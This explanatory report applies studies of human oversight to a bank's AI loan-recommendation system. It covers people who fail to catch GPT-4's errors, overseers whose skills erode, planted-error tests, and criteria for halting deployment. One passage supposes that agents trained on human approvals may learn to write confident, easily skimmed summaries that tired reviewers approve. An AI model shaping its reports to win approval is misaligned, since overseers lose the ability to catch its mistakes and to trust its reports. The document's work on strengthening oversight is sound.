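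Participants in the first experiment could consult only the AI and spent about seven minutes on each question. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first answer, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

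People with the list got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Ten others who did the research without any AI got 73%. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have scored 75%, so roughly 16 hours of checking per person produced no gain.

The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took any support for one of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. A loan officer who confirms that the applicant missed two payments could make the same mistake and feel surer that the bank should refuse her.

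The list may have failed because it wasn't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among the first 67 participants, the list slightly but significantly reduced accuracy. The effect disappeared among the remaining 39, who got $15 for each correct answer and clearer permission to take longer, but that group was small. The models are also old. A better model would probably write a better list, but it would also make fewer and subtler mistakes.

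An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results, with people who talked with an AI model doing better than both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The successful participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't. Loan officers sometimes do, for instance after speaking to the applicant, so the trial files should include whatever officers would normally learn for themselves.

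### Whether overseers lose their skills

A trial of a few weeks can't show how officers will perform after a year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when the machine fails.

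Agents make this worse, in their view, because they produce more text than anyone can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop reading. If developers train the agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

The cited evidence is suggestive. A colonoscopy study comes closest to the claim. It linked exposure to AI with a risk that doctors would lose skill, but it was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In another study, experienced developers supervising coding agents took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are shortcuts rather than a decline over time. A third study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure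 how well someone catches errors. None of these studies shows how quickly a loan officer's judgment would fade.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works. This reply is fair for agents but weaker for the loan system, because a single recommendation with a few arguments is closer to a search result. The reply would be stronger if the bank's system also collected the documents and wrote to applicants by itself.

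The bank can test this itself. Officers could decide a set of files without the AI before launch and a similar set every few months, alongside colleagues who don't have the system yet. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in everyday work and giving an officer who misses them a break, a different task or more training. The bank would have to remove those errors before they reached an applicant.

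They also propose tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether people still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior just to score well. For example, an officer who knows that the bank counts opened documents can open them without reading them.

### Results that should stop a deployment

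The bank should write down its limits before the trial, and someone who doesn't benefit from the launch should judge the results. Any of these should stop it:

- **Officers make costlier mistakes with the system than without it.** The bank shouldn't use it at all.
- **Two-sided reasons catch no more of the AI's mistakes than a recommendation alone,** or the extra right recommendations that officers reject do more harm than the extra catches prevent. The bank shouldn't present the arguments as a safeguard.
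- **Officers become more confident in wrong recommendations after reading the arguments.** This should stop the launch even if overall accuracy rises, because the bank is relying on those officers to notice mistakes.
- **One serious kind of error nearly always gets through.** If officers catch most arithmetic mistakes but almost never notice another customer's payment record, a good average won't help the applicants whose records were mixed up.
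- **Officers find errors, but their corrections don't lead to the right decision.** The bank has to repair the correction process and repeat the trial.

If the AI alone does better than every group of officers, the bank can't claim that human review makes its decisions more accurate. It may still need officers for legal reasons or to hear appeals, but it should then test them in those roles.

After launch, the bank should suspend the system if officers' unaided decisions become clearly worse than those of colleagues who haven't used it, or if officers start missing planted errors that they used to catch. The bank can suspend the system only if it still has enough officers who can decide loans without it.
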